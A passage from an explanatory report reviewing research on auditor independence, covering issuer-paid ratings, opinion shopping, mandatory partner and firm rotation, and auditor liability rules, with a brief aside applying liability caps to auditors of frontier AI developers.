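Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011). Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did, on average. Afterwards the difference disappeared because S&P's ratings had risen. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

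S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This reduced a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please its new customers.

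Higher ratings can still be accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) suggests that ratings were higher because issuers gave more private information to an agency they were paying. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and these agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default than investor-paid ones. Both explanations may be partly right, since an agency could learn more about every issuer and still inflate its ratings for the most valuable ones.

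This comparison is better than the Gujarat experiment at isolating the effect of who pays, because the experiment changed several things at once. But the comparison has nothing like Gujarat's back-checks to establish the right answer for each bond. The benefit from private information should also be smaller in auditing, because an auditor can refuse to give an opinion if the client withholds records, whoever pays the fee.

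### Former auditors who work for the client

Auditors also have personal ties to their clients, and companies often hire people from the firm that audits them. In *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) studied companies in 1998 and 1999 that employed a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director. These companies had larger abnormal accruals than others, both in absolute size and in the direction that raises profit. In a letter to the SEC, Geiger (2002) reported a similar result for companies that hired finance chiefs and controllers from their current audit firm. He noted that his data could not test whether restricting such hiring would work.

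A former partner might know how to get doubtful figures past old colleagues, or the colleagues might trust the partner too much. Companies with complicated accounts may also have both larger abnormal accruals and more need to hire former auditors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires former auditors to wait a year before they take a role overseeing a client's financial reporting. Christensen, Omer and colleagues (2019) examined Big Four clients from 2004 to 2012 in *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*. Companies with a former partner of their auditor on the audit committee had fewer restatements, were less likely to be late in reporting weaknesses in their controls, and paid 3% less for their audits. They were also 21% less likely to dismiss the auditor, according to UC Davis' *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni*.

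Keeping the same auditor could have made these companies' audits look better than they were, because no new auditor came in to find old mistakes. The effect should be small, since at the PCAOB's average rates a 21% fall in auditor changes would reduce restatements by only about 4%. Well-run companies may also be more likely to appoint an experienced auditor to the committee, although Christensen and colleagues weighted their comparison group to allow for this. The Center for Audit Quality, an organisation of the audit profession, funded the study.

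The two sets of results probably differ because the jobs differ, although the hiring rules also changed between the two periods. A finance chief prepares the accounts and may want the auditor to accept them, while an audit committee member is supposed to help the auditor challenge them. A ban on all former auditors would therefore exclude some people who may improve audits. The case for a waiting period is strongest for those who prepare the accounts.

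### How researchers detect opinion shopping

Early American studies compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one. New auditors were generally no more favourable, so the researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile. Lennox (2000) argued in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* that this was the wrong comparison.

Suppose 100 companies had clean opinions last year, their finances then got worse, and all of them changed auditor. The new auditors give unfavourable opinions to 40 of them, but the old auditors would have given unfavourable opinions to 60. Switching therefore reduced the number of unfavourable opinions by 20. A comparison with last year would miss this effect, because it would show only that unfavourable opinions rose from 0 to 40.

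Nobody can observe the opinion that the old auditor would have given, so Lennox estimates it. He first fits a statistical model to companies that kept their auditor as well as companies that changed. It predicts an unfavourable opinion from a company's previous opinion, its size and financial health, and whether it has a new auditor. The model also allows new auditors to react differently to the same facts. He then uses it to calculate two probabilities for every company, one for each choice it could have made:

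gain from switching = chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor − chance if it changes

Lennox concludes that companies are shopping for opinions if they dismiss their auditors more often when this gain is larger. He found this pattern among British companies. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to 828 dismissals and 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor in the United States from 1996 to 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140 cases, which is fewer than one in 100 of all the decisions in the sample.

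The estimate depends on how well the model predicts opinions that no auditor gave. Managers and auditors know things about a company that its published ratios don't show, and this knowledge could affect both the dismissal and the opinion. Lennox's other findings make the shopping explanation more convincing. Suspected shoppers dismissed their auditors later in the reporting period, when managers would have had a better idea of the coming opinion and a new auditor would have had less time to find problems. Audit committees were also more likely to disapprove of these dismissals, and when a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave.

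The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on audit committees don't seem to have stopped opinion shopping. A study of more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012, reported by Compliance Week, found that they could still shop for an auditor less likely to issue a warning. Shopping was associated with lower audit quality and more reporting failures. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) points out that companies can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor. A count of dismissals would miss those cases.

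In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) used Lennox's method in *Opinion-shopping* and found that companies successfully shopped between audit firms but not between partners in the same firm. Chen and colleagues (2016) had found shopping between partners in China, so the practice seems to depend on how each country's audit market works. More competition between audit firms goes with more shopping, according to The Trusted Professional's *Study*, as McLennan and Park's model would predict.

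Some companies that get a better opinion after a move had an innocent reason for moving. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on clients that moved between offices of the same audit firm. They tended to choose larger offices with relevant expertise, and the researchers concluded that they wanted better information rather than a way to hide bad news.

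### Offices that lose business after adverse reports

A strict auditor may also lose clients it has never criticised. Auditors of larger US companies must give a separate opinion on the company's internal controls, the checks meant to catch errors in its accounts. The opinion is adverse if the auditor finds a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the checks would miss a material error. An adverse opinion embarrasses the managers, but it suggests that the auditor did the job properly, so companies that valued strict auditing would not avoid the auditor because of it.

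*Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) found that audit offices grew more slowly after issuing adverse opinions. The 2019 version used 4,996 yearly records of American audit offices from 2004 to 2016. It left out clients that received an adverse opinion and then changed auditor, so that the results would reflect the office's reputation with everyone else. Each additional adverse opinion was associated with 2.2% lower growth in the number of clients over the next year and 6.1% lower growth in fees. For an average office with 13 clients, that is about one fewer client for every three or four adverse opinions. The fee effect is larger than a typical office's annual fee growth of 5.4%.

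The effect was stronger when the adverse opinion went to a large client or described a more serious weakness. It was smaller in the second year and undetectable in the third. Clients that left for another office tended to choose one that gave fewer adverse opinions, and the offices they left ended up with less risky clients.

Cowle and Rowe conclude that companies with something to hide were avoiding strict auditors. An office might instead have dropped its own risky clients after a bad year, which would also leave it smaller and safer, but this explains less well why the clients chose more lenient offices. Some of the fee result could come from troubled clients that stayed, if they paid for extra work in the year of the adverse opinion and less afterwards, so the loss of clients is stronger evidence than the fee result.

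Lenient auditors also lose business when they get caught. Cowle and Rowe cite a 2015 study by Swanquist and Whited, which found that audit offices lost local market share after a client's restatement. But a restatement may come years later or never, while the losses from an adverse opinion come within a year. These results suggest that an auditor who reports a problem at one client risks losing some of the profit from its other clients as well as the quasi-rent from that one.

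There is better evidence that auditors lose business for being strict than that fees generally affect their opinions. Researchers have found successful opinion shopping in several countries, and in the United States both before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The results on fees vary with the measure and the period, and even Biswas and colleagues' recent evidence of harm is concentrated around 2002.

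It is harder to say how often auditors give in to this pressure. Mauro Botta, a former senior manager at PwC, alleged in a 2018 lawsuit that a partner told him the firm could not report a material weakness because it "would not have been market competitive". Adverse opinions fell from about 16% of all control opinions in the first years of the requirement to about 5% in 2018. Companies may have fixed their controls during that time, which would fit the low restatement rate that Doxey and colleagues report. Auditors may also have issued fewer adverse opinions because they learned that these hurt their business.

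## Evidence on auditor rotation

A client has power over its auditor because it can threaten to take away years of future fees. Rotation rules weaken that threat by setting a date when the auditor must leave, whatever it reports. Partner rotation requires the accountant who leads the audit to hand over to a colleague at the same firm, which keeps the client. Firm rotation requires the client to hire a different firm.

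As an audit firm's term runs out, the future surplus it expects from the client (its quasi-rent) shrinks. In the earlier example, the loss from being caught had to exceed $12.3 million to keep the auditor honest when ten more years of surplus were at stake, but only $1.8 million when one year was left. Partner rotation doesn't change the surplus the firm has at stake, although it gives the departing partner less reason to please the client.

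Either kind of rotation also brings in someone who did not approve last year's work and may question it, which supporters call a "fresh look". The outgoing auditor may try harder to leave no mistakes, knowing that a successor will soon study the same accounts.

The drawback of rotation is that the new auditor knows less about the company. After eight years with a company, an auditor may know which subsidiary tends to record sales too early and which manager gives vague answers. A successor has to learn this from scratch, so the first audits take longer and may still miss more. If the term is short, the successor may not think it worth learning.

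### The American and European rules

The United States requires only partner rotation. Before 2002, a lead partner could usually stay for up to seven years and return after two. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to a stricter rule, under which the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must each leave after five years and stay away for another five.

In 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on requiring audit firm rotation. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a requirement, and FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* reports that the PCAOB dropped the idea after legislators objected.

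A 2006 European Union directive required audit partners to rotate, and the EU added firm rotation in 2014. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) sets out the rules for "public-interest entities", which include listed companies, banks and insurers. Lead audit partners must leave the audit after seven years and audit firms after ten. A firm can return after four years. Member states may set shorter limits. They may also let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or up to 24 if two firms share the audit.

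The extensions weaken the rule considerably. Accountancy Europe (2022) counted 18 European countries that allow a longer term after a tender, most commonly another ten years. The existing firm can win the tender, so with a ten-year extension it can keep a client for two decades. The EU also phased the rule in slowly, so many of the forced changes are recent. A firm that had already audited a company for 11 to 19 years in 2014 could stay until 2023.

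### Changing the partner

*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) provides some of the best evidence for partner rotation. It uses Chinese data on audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require to a company's draft accounts before publication. Such data are rarely available, and they are a more direct measure of whether auditors catch errors than abnormal accruals are. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year before a forced rotation and in the new partner's first year.

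The rise in adjustments in a new partner's first year fits a fresh look at the accounts. The rise in a departing partner's last year fits partners acting in their own interest, since someone about to leave worries less about angering the client and more about a successor's scrutiny. Managers might also have submitted worse drafts to test a new partner, but that would not explain the extra adjustments before the change.

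American partners seem to behave differently. Their names were not public until 2017, so Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used the PCAOB's internal data in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*. They followed 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014 and identified 3,852 partner rotations, 62% of them due to the five-year limit. They checked whether accruals, restatements, audit opinions or inspection findings changed over a partner's five years.

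Companies announced more restatements in the two years after a rotation, perhaps because new partners found old errors, but the other measures showed no trend. The sample was large enough to detect a yearly change in abnormal accruals as small as 0.09% of a company's assets, which is $900,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets.

Audit firms worked to keep quality steady when partners changed. In a new partner's first year, the audit took more hours and earned a lower fee. Over the following years, hours fell and fees rose. For large and complex clients, total partner hours rose before the handover instead, which suggests that the successor was shadowing the outgoing partner. Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, but it may also make the new partner's view of the client less fresh.

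These results are better evidence against shortening the five-year limit on partner tenure than against having a limit at all. They compare a partner's first year with the fifth, and no American partner in the sample could legally stay for a tenth. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline.

*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (2014) found that American companies' reporting got worse after a change of partner. Gipper and colleagues' later finding deserves more weight because they knew the partners' names and compared each client with itself over time, while the 2014 study had to infer when partners changed.

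The American data also show why researchers should separate forced changes of partner from other changes. When a partner left before the five-year limit, the client was more likely to have restated its accounts in the year before. The link was strongest where the partner had no ordinary reason for leaving, such as retirement or promotion. Audit firms apparently replaced some partners because their audits were bad. A study that mixed these cases with forced rotations could mistake recovery from an unusually bad year for a benefit of rotation.

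Law and market structure may explain much of the difference between China and the United States. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese listed companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a forced change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Audits did not improve where legal institutions were stronger or a few large firms dominated. American partners already have to worry about lawsuits and inspections, so rotation may improve their audits less.

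Departing partners may also care less about the quality of their work. Winn's experiment, *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, found that experienced auditors planned to put in less effort in the year before a forced partner rotation, though the drop was smaller when the risk of inspection was high. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Chinese result. A partner in the final year has less reason to hide problems but may also be less motivated to look for them. Which effect is larger could depend on who checks the work afterwards.

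### Changing the firm

Most companies that change audit firms do so by choice, and they may be in trouble or looking for a lenient opinion. In Gipper and colleagues' sample, only 2.3% of clients changed firms each year. The new firms charged much less in the first year and worked many more hours. They were more likely to report a material weakness in the client's controls, but PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find faults in their audits. New firms may therefore notice more problems at the client but also make more mistakes.

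Italy is a better place to study forced changes because it has required listed companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, found that newly appointed firms discounted their fees at first but later raised them by more than enough to recover the discount. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a rotation than in later years. They concluded that the Italian evidence does not support firm rotation.

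If auditors do worse work in their first three years with a client, the length of their term greatly affects how many audits are worse. Italy limited audit firms to nine years with a client, so over time at least a third of audits would fall in those first three years. At the rate companies changed auditors in the American sample, only about 7% would. The minimum share is 30% under the EU's ten-year limit and 15% under a 20-year limit.

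Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason audits are weak in the early years. Italian auditors served three-year terms that the client could renew twice, so they had a reason to please the client during the first six years but not during the last three. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014) tested whether this affected their work, and according to Bocconi University's summary, the best audits came in the last term. This suggests that auditors are stricter when the client can no longer reward them with another contract, since learning about the company should have produced most of the improvement earlier.

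This evidence supports a fixed term more than rotation itself. A single nine-year term without renewals would remove the auditor's need to seek reappointment and still leave time to learn. It would also make a lazy auditor harder to replace, so a regulator would need another way to remove one.

Requiring both partner and firm rotation can also leave some partners with short terms. Italy limited partners to seven years and firms to nine, so if a firm served its full term and its first partner stayed for seven years, the second had only two. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality at clients whose partner had the shorter term. They argue that these partners gain less from learning about the client and that their predecessors pass on too little knowledge. The EU's limits could produce the same pattern, with seven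 years for one partner and three for the next.

South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010, which let researchers compare audits before and after the rule. Kwon, Lim and Simnett's *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* found no significant change in abnormal accruals at companies that had to rotate. Their audit fees rose, but so did fees at companies that kept their auditors, so the rule may not have caused all of the increase.

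Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, also concluded that the Korean rule had failed to achieve its aim. However, companies that had to move from a smaller firm to one of the Big Four generally had lower abnormal accruals. Which firm takes over the audit may therefore matter more than the change of auditor itself.

European evidence gives more support to the idea of a fresh look. Federsel examined the key audit matters in 6,103 annual reports from companies in 29 countries from 2018 to 2022. These are the main risks that auditors describe in their reports. A new audit firm changed the topics considerably, while a new partner at the same firm barely changed them. The pattern was the same for forced and voluntary changes, so companies' reasons for changing firms are unlikely to explain it.

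It is less clear that the new topics were better. A new firm may have examined the company with fewer assumptions, or it may just have a different house style. The effect appeared only in the year of the change. Federsel notes that an Italian study by Horton and colleagues (2021) found the opposite, that audits improved after a change of partner but not after a change of firm. However, the two studies measured different things, and a new firm could write about different risks and still do a worse audit if it understood those risks less well than its predecessor.

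### What the experiments add

Laboratory experiments can impose rotation at random, which no government has done. *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001) compared four sets of rules for participants playing auditors: they had to leave after a fixed time, had a guaranteed term, had both or had neither. Participants issued fewer reports biased in management's favour under the rules that included rotation. This is good evidence that a limit on future business can make people more honest. However, the participants did not have to learn how a large company works, so the experiment largely leaves out the main drawback of rotation.

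A later experiment suggests that rotation can also interfere with scepticism. In *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) paired participants playing auditors with others playing managers. Some auditors kept the same manager and others had to rotate. The experiment also varied whether auditors approached the manager's claims by asking if the manager was honest or if the manager was dishonest.

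Rotation improved audits when auditors started by assuming the manager was honest, and made them worse when auditors started by assuming the manager was dishonest. Suspicion helped auditors who stayed with the same manager, but according to Thomson Reuters (2015), that benefit "disappears and even reverses" with rotation. This may be because an auditor looking for lies learns more from repeated dealings with the same manager, and that experience is lost with rotation. The journal published a one-page correction to the paper in 2024.

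Auditing standards already require auditors to be sceptical, so the less favourable result may be more relevant. But real auditors learn from records and colleagues as well as from dealing with managers, and a new firm can usually speak to its predecessor. According to the Isenberg School of Management, the researchers advise newly rotated auditors to take extra care over fraud and to try to disprove managers' claims instead of confirming them.

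### Who can take over

European lawmakers also hoped that firm rotation would help smaller audit firms win large clients. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive*, which covers 2016 to 2020, concluded that the reform had made auditors more independent but had not increased competition as intended. Companies often invited smaller firms to bid, but those firms were less likely to take part or win when the company was more complex. Audit committee members thought rotation had improved audits, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent. Their opinions are weaker evidence than a measured fall in errors would be.

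According to its abstract, *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* estimates that the EU rule reduced the dominance of the largest audit firms little or not at all. The paper compares companies under the rule with three groups: European companies that are not publicly held, American companies, and companies in Italy, which already had audit firm rotation.

Mandatory rotation may leave a large multinational with very little choice of auditor. *Competition in the Audit Market* reports that the Big Four carried out 67% of audits of American public companies in 2010 and collected over 94% of the fees. Suppose a company needs a Big Four auditor and has to replace its current one. If another of the four sells it consulting that an auditor may not provide, and a third audits its main competitor and would rather not bid, only one candidate remains. The company might then have to pay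 more or accept a team that knows little about its industry.

When few audit firms compete, a company also has fewer alternatives if it dislikes its auditor's opinion, so its threat to leave is weaker. This may be why partner rotation had so little effect in the Chinese provinces that a few large firms dominated. Smaller companies have more auditors to choose from, which makes firm rotation easier but also gives them more chances to find a lenient one. Forced rotation also makes opinion shopping harder to spot, because investors who would normally ask why a company replaced its auditor can attribute the change to the rotation rule.

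## Evidence on auditor liability

Rotation reduces what an auditor can lose by annoying a client. Auditors have more to lose by passing bad accounts if they can be held liable, but most people who rely on an audit opinion have no right to sue over a careless one.

### Who can sue an auditor

A client can sue its auditor because the two have a contract, but after a fraud, much of the loss falls on lenders and shareholders. In 1931, New York's highest court limited their claims in *Ultramares v. Touche*. The audit firm Touche, Niven had certified that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company, was worth more than $1 million when it was insolvent. Touche supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders, and Ultramares lent money after seeing one. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that Ultramares could not recover for negligence, reasoning that auditors would otherwise face liability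 "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He left lenders free to sue for fraud.

Britain's House of Lords reached a similar conclusion in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, and then taken it over. The audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said the company had lost more than £400,000. The Lords held that auditors owe a duty to the shareholders as a body, to help them hold the directors to account, but not to an individual deciding whether to buy shares, even though many readers use the accounts for that purpose.

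American states differ on who, besides the client, can sue an auditor for negligence. In the strictest states, outsiders can sue only if the auditor had some dealings with them and knew they would rely on the accounts for a particular purpose. Others allow claims by a limited group of readers the auditor knew about, and a few have allowed claims by anyone whose reliance the auditor could have foreseen.

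Shareholders of listed companies sue auditors mostly under federal law, as Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020) explain in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*. Under Rule 10b-5, the usual route, they must show that the auditor meant to deceive or was at least reckless, which is hard to do. The financial company Doral overstated its pretax income by about $920 million, yet a court dismissed the claim against its auditor, PwC, because the judge found it more plausible that Doral had deceived PwC too. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 does not require proof of intent, but it covers only the documents a company files to sell securities to the public.

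The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made these suits less dangerous for auditors. Before then, each defendant could owe the full damages, however small its share of the blame. ICAEW gives the example of a fraud in which a court blames an employee for 80% of the loss, a software company for 10% and the auditor for 10%. If the other two had no money, the auditor would pay everything. Under the act, an auditor who did not knowingly break the law usually owes only its own share. If the loss in ICAEW's example were $100 million, the auditor would owe $10 million, or up to $15 million if the others could not pay, though an exception protects some small investors. The act also requires investors to set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent before they can see the auditor's files.

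### How much care liability can buy

*Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models the audit fee as paying for both information about the company and a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit turns out to be substandard. Readers of the audit can collect no more than the auditor can pay, so the threat of damages above that amount gives the auditor no further reason to be careful.

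A formula from Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, can show the size of this effect. Let *x* be the auditor's spending on care, in units of $100,000:

chance of passing an unsound company = 1 ÷ (1 + *x*)

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being unsound, and investors will lose $100 million if it is unsound and the auditor passes it. The auditor chooses the spending that minimises the cost of care plus expected damages. It might be liable for every unsound company it passes, or only if it also spent less than a legal standard of $900,000:

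| Most the auditor can pay | Spending if liable for every miss | Spending if liable only below the standard |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| $36 million | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| $16 million | $300,000 | $300,000 |

An auditor who spends $900,000 misses 10% of unsound companies, and one who spends $300,000 misses 25%. The standard improves the work of an auditor with $36 million because complying costs $900,000, while carelessness would cost $1.1 million in spending and expected damages. An auditor with $16 million ignores the standard because carelessness would cost it only $700,000. In this example, the standard affects only auditors with at least $25 million, a quarter of the possible loss.

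None of these auditors spends more than $900,000, because further care would cost money without adding legal protection. An auditor who has finished the required tests but still feels uneasy about a client has no legal reason to keep looking. Gao and Zhang add that detailed standards can create a "compliance mentality" and give auditors less reason to become competent. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* presents a model in which some low-skilled auditors respond to a tougher standard by doing lower-quality work.

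A legal cap on damages has the same effect as limited wealth. With a cap of $16 million, the richest auditor in the table would behave like the poorest. A small firm that audits a frontier developer could be in the same position, because a dangerous model might do far more harm than the firm could pay for. Insurance would help compensate victims, but it would encourage care only if the insurer checked the firm's work or charged careless auditors more.

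Courts can also demand too much care, because they judge an audit knowing that the company failed. Bigus and Georgiou cite experiments in which this knowledge biased jurors' views of whether an auditor had been negligent. If a judge gave the auditor credit for only two-thirds of its work, an auditor able to pay damages in full would spend $1.35 million to avoid being found negligent. If the judge credited only 40%, the auditor would have to spend $2.25 million, so it would go back to spending $900,000 and pay damages whenever it missed something. Bigus and Georgiou find that capping liability does not solve this problem, because a high cap leaves the excessive care in place and a low cap leads to too little care.

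### What auditors did when their liability changed

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 exposes auditors to more liability when a company is about to sell shares to the public than they face in later audits, so comparing the two is one way to test whether liability affects auditing. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, found that accruals, the part of profit that has not arrived as cash, were negative in accounts audited before the listing and lower than in accounts audited afterwards. Owners about to sell shares would like to report high profits, so one would expect lenient auditors to allow higher accruals before the listing. Auditors also charged more before the listing, and a substantial part of the fee was associated with their exposure under the act.

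However, a listing changes much more than the auditor's liability. Companies may use the money they raise to buy inventory or extend credit to customers, which increases accruals without any manipulation. Cautious accounts are also not necessarily accurate.

The 1995 act offers a test in the other direction. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, studied 694 financially stressed companies that entered bankruptcy between 1991 and 2001. After the act, auditors were significantly less likely to have given these companies a going-concern warning, and the drop was especially large at the six biggest firms. The act covered the whole country, so the study has no comparison group of auditors whose liability stayed the same. All the major American audit firms had also become limited liability partnerships in 1994, so it is almost impossible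 to separate the effects of the two changes.

Comparing states avoids much of this problem. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) compared states by whether outsiders can sue for negligence and by how courts divide damages among defendants. Distressed companies were more likely to get a going-concern warning in states where auditors faced more liability. After California sharply restricted outsiders' claims in 1992 and New Jersey did the same in 1995, warnings in both states fell relative to those elsewhere. New Jersey's change came in the same year as the federal act, but the act also applied to the comparison companies, so it can't easily explain the difference.

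State liability rules seem to affect accounts as well as warnings. *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (Gaver, Paterson and Pacini) used 3,107 observations of the reserves that insurers hold against future claims and concluded that state liability standards influenced the insurers' auditors.

A 2008 Supreme Court ruling, *Stoneridge*, made it harder for investors to sue auditors for helping with a client's fraud. In *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?*, Anna Bergman Brown and colleagues found that the Big Four then took on more clients with a high risk of lawsuits and dropped fewer of them. The firms also charged these clients lower audit fees and gave them fewer going-concern warnings than before. The financial crisis came at the same time and could have affected fees and the choice of clients, but it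 explains the fall in warnings less well because a crisis should have produced more of them.

### When partners' homes are no longer at stake

Limiting partners' personal liability seems to do less harm. Before 2001, most British audit partners could lose their savings and homes because of a colleague's mistake. If a firm with $50 million lost a lawsuit for $150 million, its partners could have to pay the other $100 million themselves. A new law then let firms become limited liability partnerships, in which only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk.

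*The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) compared 38 firms that adopted this protection with 57 that did not, using 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008. It found no significant change in modified opinions, abnormal accruals, audit fees or the number of clients. The firms that adopted the protection did shift towards riskier work, with listed companies' share of their audit fees rising by 2.7 percentage points.

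Partners also did not move their money out of their firms. Among the 21 firms with data, the average partner's stake rose in 13 and fell in 8. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye 1995) had predicted that wealthy auditors would take money out once the law protected what they held outside the firm.

This is good evidence that auditors do not need to risk their homes over a colleague's mistakes. It does not show that liability is useless, because the firm's assets and the negligent partner's own wealth were still at stake. Partners had less reason to watch each other but more reason to be careful themselves, since their own care now protected their homes. These two effects may have cancelled out. Evidence from China fits this explanation. Firth and colleagues, cited by Lennox and Li, found that audit firms organised as limited companies, which protect even the negligent partner, gave fewer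 modified opinions than partnerships with unlimited liability.

### The shrinking threat in the United States

American shareholders sued auditors much less often in the mid-2010s than in the early 2000s. Honigsberg and colleagues collected federal class actions from January 1996 to June 2016. Shareholders named 137 auditor defendants in suits filed from 2002 to 2004, but only 13 in suits filed from 2014 to mid-2016. Known payments by auditors fell from $1.37 billion for suits filed in 2002–2004 to $21 million for those filed in 2011–2013, although a few of the later cases were still open. *The Changing Landscape of Auditor Litigation and Its Implication for Audit Quality* (2018), by the same researchers, reports that courts dismissed 23% of Rule 10b-5 claims against auditors filed in 1996–1998 and 69% of those filed in 2011–2013.

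Better audits could explain some of this, so Honigsberg and colleagues looked at what happened after severe restatements, which cut reported profit by at least 10%. From 2002 to mid-2016, shareholders sued the auditor within a year in only about 2% of these cases and the company's managers in 10%. The auditor's chance of being sued fell by about two percentage points after 2011, a large drop from such a low level.

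In 2011 the Supreme Court decided in *Janus* that a defendant is liable under Rule 10b-5 only for statements over which it has "ultimate authority". For an auditor, that generally means the audit report and not the client's accounts, even if the auditor helped prepare them. Courts in some regions had previously been more generous to investors. Relative to suits elsewhere, suits in those regions that were filed before the ruling but resolved after it were more likely to be dismissed, and auditors paid less to settle them. The test used only 59 auditor defendants. James Park's *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* (2017) found no link between narrower liability rules and settlements, but its data ended in 2007, before *Janus*.

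A rate of 2% is below even the 5% chance of being caught in the earlier example of an auditor deciding whether to hide a problem. An auditor who knowingly hid something would presumably face a higher risk than the average auditor of a company that restates its accounts. Regulators can also punish auditors, and clients and others can sue them in state courts. But federal shareholder suits alone now give an auditor little reason to risk losing a valuable client.

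### The claims over Wirecard

Investors in Wirecard are still trying to recover their losses from EY more than six years after the company collapsed. German courts had paused many individual suits while a court in Munich heard a model case to settle questions common to many investors. In February 2025 the Munich court excluded the claims against EY from that case, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in October 2026, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). Schebitz (2026) explains in *Wirecard* that claims against an auditor fall outside the older version of the law on model cases. The ruling therefore does not settle whether EY is liable.

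In *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), Schirp & Partner, the model plaintiff's lawyers, welcomed the ruling. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that investors' lawyers want to resume the individual suits. The investors' claims are still difficult to prove, because German law generally requires shareholders who have no contract with the auditor to show that it harmed them intentionally, though courts may infer intent from extreme recklessness.

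When EY was signing Wirecard's accounts, Germany also capped a careless auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million per audit. Wirecard's missing cash was almost 500 times that amount. Parliament has since raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence.

### What liability costs

Auditors who fear lawsuits may protect themselves in ways that harm their readers. Researchers examined more than 1,500 securities lawsuits filed from 1996 to 2016, according to UCLA Anderson Review. After shareholders sued one client of an audit office, the office's other clients made their reporting more conservative, while comparable companies with different auditors barely changed theirs. Some of the more conservative accounts may have become less accurate as a result. Some of the extra going-concern warnings in high-liability states could also be false alarms.

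Companies pay higher fees to cover the auditor's liability risk, and the riskiest companies may struggle to find a large firm willing to audit them. Bergman Brown and colleagues' results suggest that lower liability eases both problems, though the companies that benefit are the ones whose accounts most need a strict auditor. Deng and Shibano (2012), in *Auditors' Liability, Investments and Capital Markets*, predict that more liability reduces audit failures and makes capital for new projects cheaper, but also leads companies to make fewer profitable investments. Temple University's *What happens when auditors are sued?* reports that companies can borrow more easily when their auditors face a higher risk of lawsuits, which suggests that lenders value the protection.

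The most serious worry is that a lawsuit could destroy one of the Big Four and leave large companies with only three auditors to choose from. Lawsuits bankrupted Laventhol & Horwath, then America's seventh-largest audit firm, in 1990. Lennox and Li cite a 2006 estimate by London Economics that an award of €200–400 million could bring down a Big Four firm's British business. ICAEW says the largest firms can't buy enough insurance.

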